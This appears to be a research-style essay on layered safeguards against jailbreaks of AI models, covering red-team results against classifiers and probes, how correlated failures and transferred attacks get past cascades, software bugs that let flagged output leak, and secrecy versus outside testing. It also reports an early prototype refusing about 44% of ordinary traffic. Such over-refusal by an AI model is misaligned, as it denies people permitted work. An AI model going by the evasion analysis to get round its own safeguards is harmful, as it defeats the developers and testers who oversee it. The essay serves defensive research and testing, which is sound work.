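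The prototype achieved this partly by being so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Anthropic's chatbot. An improved version trained on the same rules refused 1.74% and stopped more of the recorded attacks, but the participants had not designed those attacks to beat it. The version for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the main model by 23.7%.

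Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four systems, using eight questions. They counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
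| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is large and clear, but the differences in robustness are less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence of an improvement. The tests also used different guarded models, and the later ones had some new questions and higher rewards.

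False alarms improved less than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because that figure compares the final system with the one in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate systems.

All these attackers could query the system and see what it blocked, and Sharma and colleagues also told their attackers how the system was built. An attacker who couldn't query the system would probably do considerably worse.

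### Three conditions at once

To get a harmful answer out of such a system, an altered request has to meet three conditions. It has to pass the check on the request, the guarded model has to understand it and answer usefully, and the answer has to pass as well. The attacker's chance of success is

*P(passes input check) × P(useful answer, given that) × P(answer passes, given both)*.

A substitute for the classifier helps mainly with the first condition. For the second, the attacker also has to predict how the guarded model will react to the altered wording, which can make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions. The model got 74.2% right when asked normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would give 25%. The gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks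 could reduce accuracy less.

The third condition is especially hard to meet without queries, because the guarded model writes the answer that the output check reads. The attacker can influence that answer but can't see it in advance.

If two checks each miss 15% of altered requests and their failures are independent, 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 15% get past both and the extra check has added nothing. For cases in between, the share is

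*p² + ρ × p(1 − p)*,

where *p* is the share that each check misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. With *p* = 0.15, a correlation of 0.5 gives 8.6%. Even a correlation of 0.2 gives 4.8%, more than twice the independent figure.

This arithmetic assumes that either check can block the request. In a cascade, the second stage sees only what the first stage flags, so a request gets through if either stage misses it:

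| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 2.25% | 15% |
| Both checks must flag | 27.75% | 15% |

A cascade of two equally good classifiers is therefore weaker than either classifier alone unless they miss the same requests. Designers can address this by making the first stage flag far more than it needs to. If the first stage misses only 1% of attacks and the two stages fail independently, the cascade misses 15.85%, close to what the second stage would miss by itself. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their two-classifier cascade to flag the vast majority of known attacks. This split saves money but doesn't add protection. The probe in the final system can add protection because its score also counts in the final decision.

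Sharma and colleagues' prototype roughly shows how two blocking checks combine in practice. On a sample of recorded attack attempts, about 14% succeeded against the main model's safety training alone, 2% once the input classifier was on, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. An equally strong output classifier would have left about 0.3% if its failures were independent of the input classifier's, and 2% if they were identical. The measured 0.5% is closer to independence, but a weaker output classifier with independent failures could give the same result.

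*STACK* (2025), a study of layered safeguards, reported that attacks succeeded 33% of the time when transferred from substitutes and 71% of the time with black-box access to the target.

Correlation between requests also matters, because a dangerous project usually takes many answers. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a 50-step process to illustrate this. Each step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed help and 50% of the time with partial help, and the guarded model gives full detail on 60% of steps and partial help on the rest. If the steps are independent, the safeguards make completing the process roughly 100,000 times less likely than with an unguarded model. If instead an attack gets full detail on every step in 60% of cases and partial help on every step in the rest, the attacker's overall chance falls by only about 40%, because in 60% of cases the safeguards don't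 reduce it. This is a good reason to concentrate on universal attacks, as both papers do.

### Why classifiers miss the same requests

Some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half of all altered requests never get past either classifier, while the other half get past each one 30% of the time, independently. Each classifier still misses 15% overall, but 4.5% of requests get past both, twice the 2.25% given by multiplying the two overall miss rates. This can happen even if the classifiers share no particular flaw.

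If the developer trains every classifier on examples generated from one constitution, a gap in the constitution can become a gap in all of them. Classifiers with the same base model may also share fragile features that the base model learned in pretraining.

A shared policy causes a different kind of joint failure, in which each classifier works as intended. In tests of Claude Fable 5.1 described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), outside testers obtained working exploits in four sessions, with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allowed most of what the testers had asked of Fable 5.1, so more classifiers trained on the same policy would probably have let those requests through too.

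Software bugs can also defeat good classifiers. In Sharma and colleagues' prototype, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and one report of it looked at first like a universal attack. Cunningham and colleagues found other bugs that worked as attacks, and they treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

Failures can also coincide less often than they would by chance. If a heavier disguise gets a request past the input check but makes the guarded model misunderstand it, the attacker succeeds less often than if passing the check and being understood were independent.

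Cunningham and colleagues provide some direct evidence on which classifiers fail together. They used two separate classifiers of different sizes and a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to score about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's was lower than that between the two separate classifiers' scores, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's also stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two separate classifiers' scores helped only modestly.

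This suggests that a developer gains more from adding a different kind of classifier than from another of the same kind. But the correlation covers all scores on the attack attempts, not just the misses at a fixed threshold. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure success, although equal weights did almost as well for the pairs that included a probe. And the probe differed from the separate classifiers in its underlying model, its training method and the information it received, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

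### Do private representations protect a probe?

An outsider can't see the internal representations of a model whose weights are secret, so he can't calculate how a change in wording would affect a probe's score. Attacks prepared elsewhere might still work on the probe. Gupta and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns changes made directly to a representation, while a user changes the text.

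Whether probes resist transfer therefore depends on how differently they and the attacker's substitute respond to altered text. Probes' lower correlation with separate classifiers is some evidence that they resist it, since the substitute is likely to be a separate classifier.

Apart from secrecy, a probe has an advantage over a separate classifier, which can fail because it can't interpret a request that the guarded model can. The probe uses the guarded model's own internal values, so a disguise that hides the meaning from that model will usually spoil its answer as well. The attacker needs wording that the model can interpret but that doesn't raise the probe's score. Such wording may well exist, because the probe only adds up the internal values with fixed weights, while the model can use the same information in much more complicated ways.

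When the researchers set the probe to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attempts in the 7,000 recorded exchanges produced a harmful answer without triggering it. The probe nearly matched the larger of the two separate classifiers. This is encouraging, but the 1.4% figure isn't a transfer rate, because the total includes attempts that would have failed against almost any safeguard. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so some of its robustness may come from reacting more to a request's subject than to its purpose.

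Any protection here would come from keeping the weights secret, not from the architecture, as with a guard model built on an unreleased base. Upgrading the main model also requires a new probe, which changes the guard system even if the safety rules stay the same.

### Secrecy and outside testing

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

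Anthropic and OpenAI now publish outlines of their guard systems. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 has the same two-stage arrangement as Cunningham and colleagues' final system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals by the model, classifiers around it and offline detection, and mentions that the company added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. OpenAI has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so the same wording can succeed from one account and fail from another. Neither description gives thresholds or names the model behind the separate classifiers.

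The argument for secrecy is that someone attacking without querying the target needs a good substitute for it, and every published detail helps them build or choose one. Successful attacks on Gmail's malware scanner fell sharply, which fits the argument, but Google strengthened the defence and kept parts of it secret at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the secrecy contributed.

Knowing that a guard system runs a probe followed by a language model gives an attacker little idea of which wording will pass. The weights, training examples and exact thresholds would help far more, and a developer can keep those private while publishing the overall design.

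The argument for outside testing is that developers overlook weaknesses in their own systems. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the paid participants found no universal attack on the cascade of two separate classifiers, but experts outside that programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a reported attack on Fable 5 led Anthropic to build a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

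Outside testing is also more necessary when a system has several layers, because a working layer can hide a broken one. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when its biology classifiers were switched off. Every version with full production safeguards refused the same requests, so a test of the complete system would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

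SecureBio could do this because OpenAI gave it access to non-public configurations. Secrecy and outside testing are therefore compatible, as long as the developer lets testers switch off individual layers. Testing the whole system through the public interface is much less informative, since a low success rate could mean that every layer works or that only one does.

Developers could also publish more results at little risk. For a fixed set of attacks, they could report the share that each layer misses alone and the share that all the layers miss. Outsiders could then calculate how much the layers' failures overlap, and the developers would not have to reveal any thresholds, training examples or weights.
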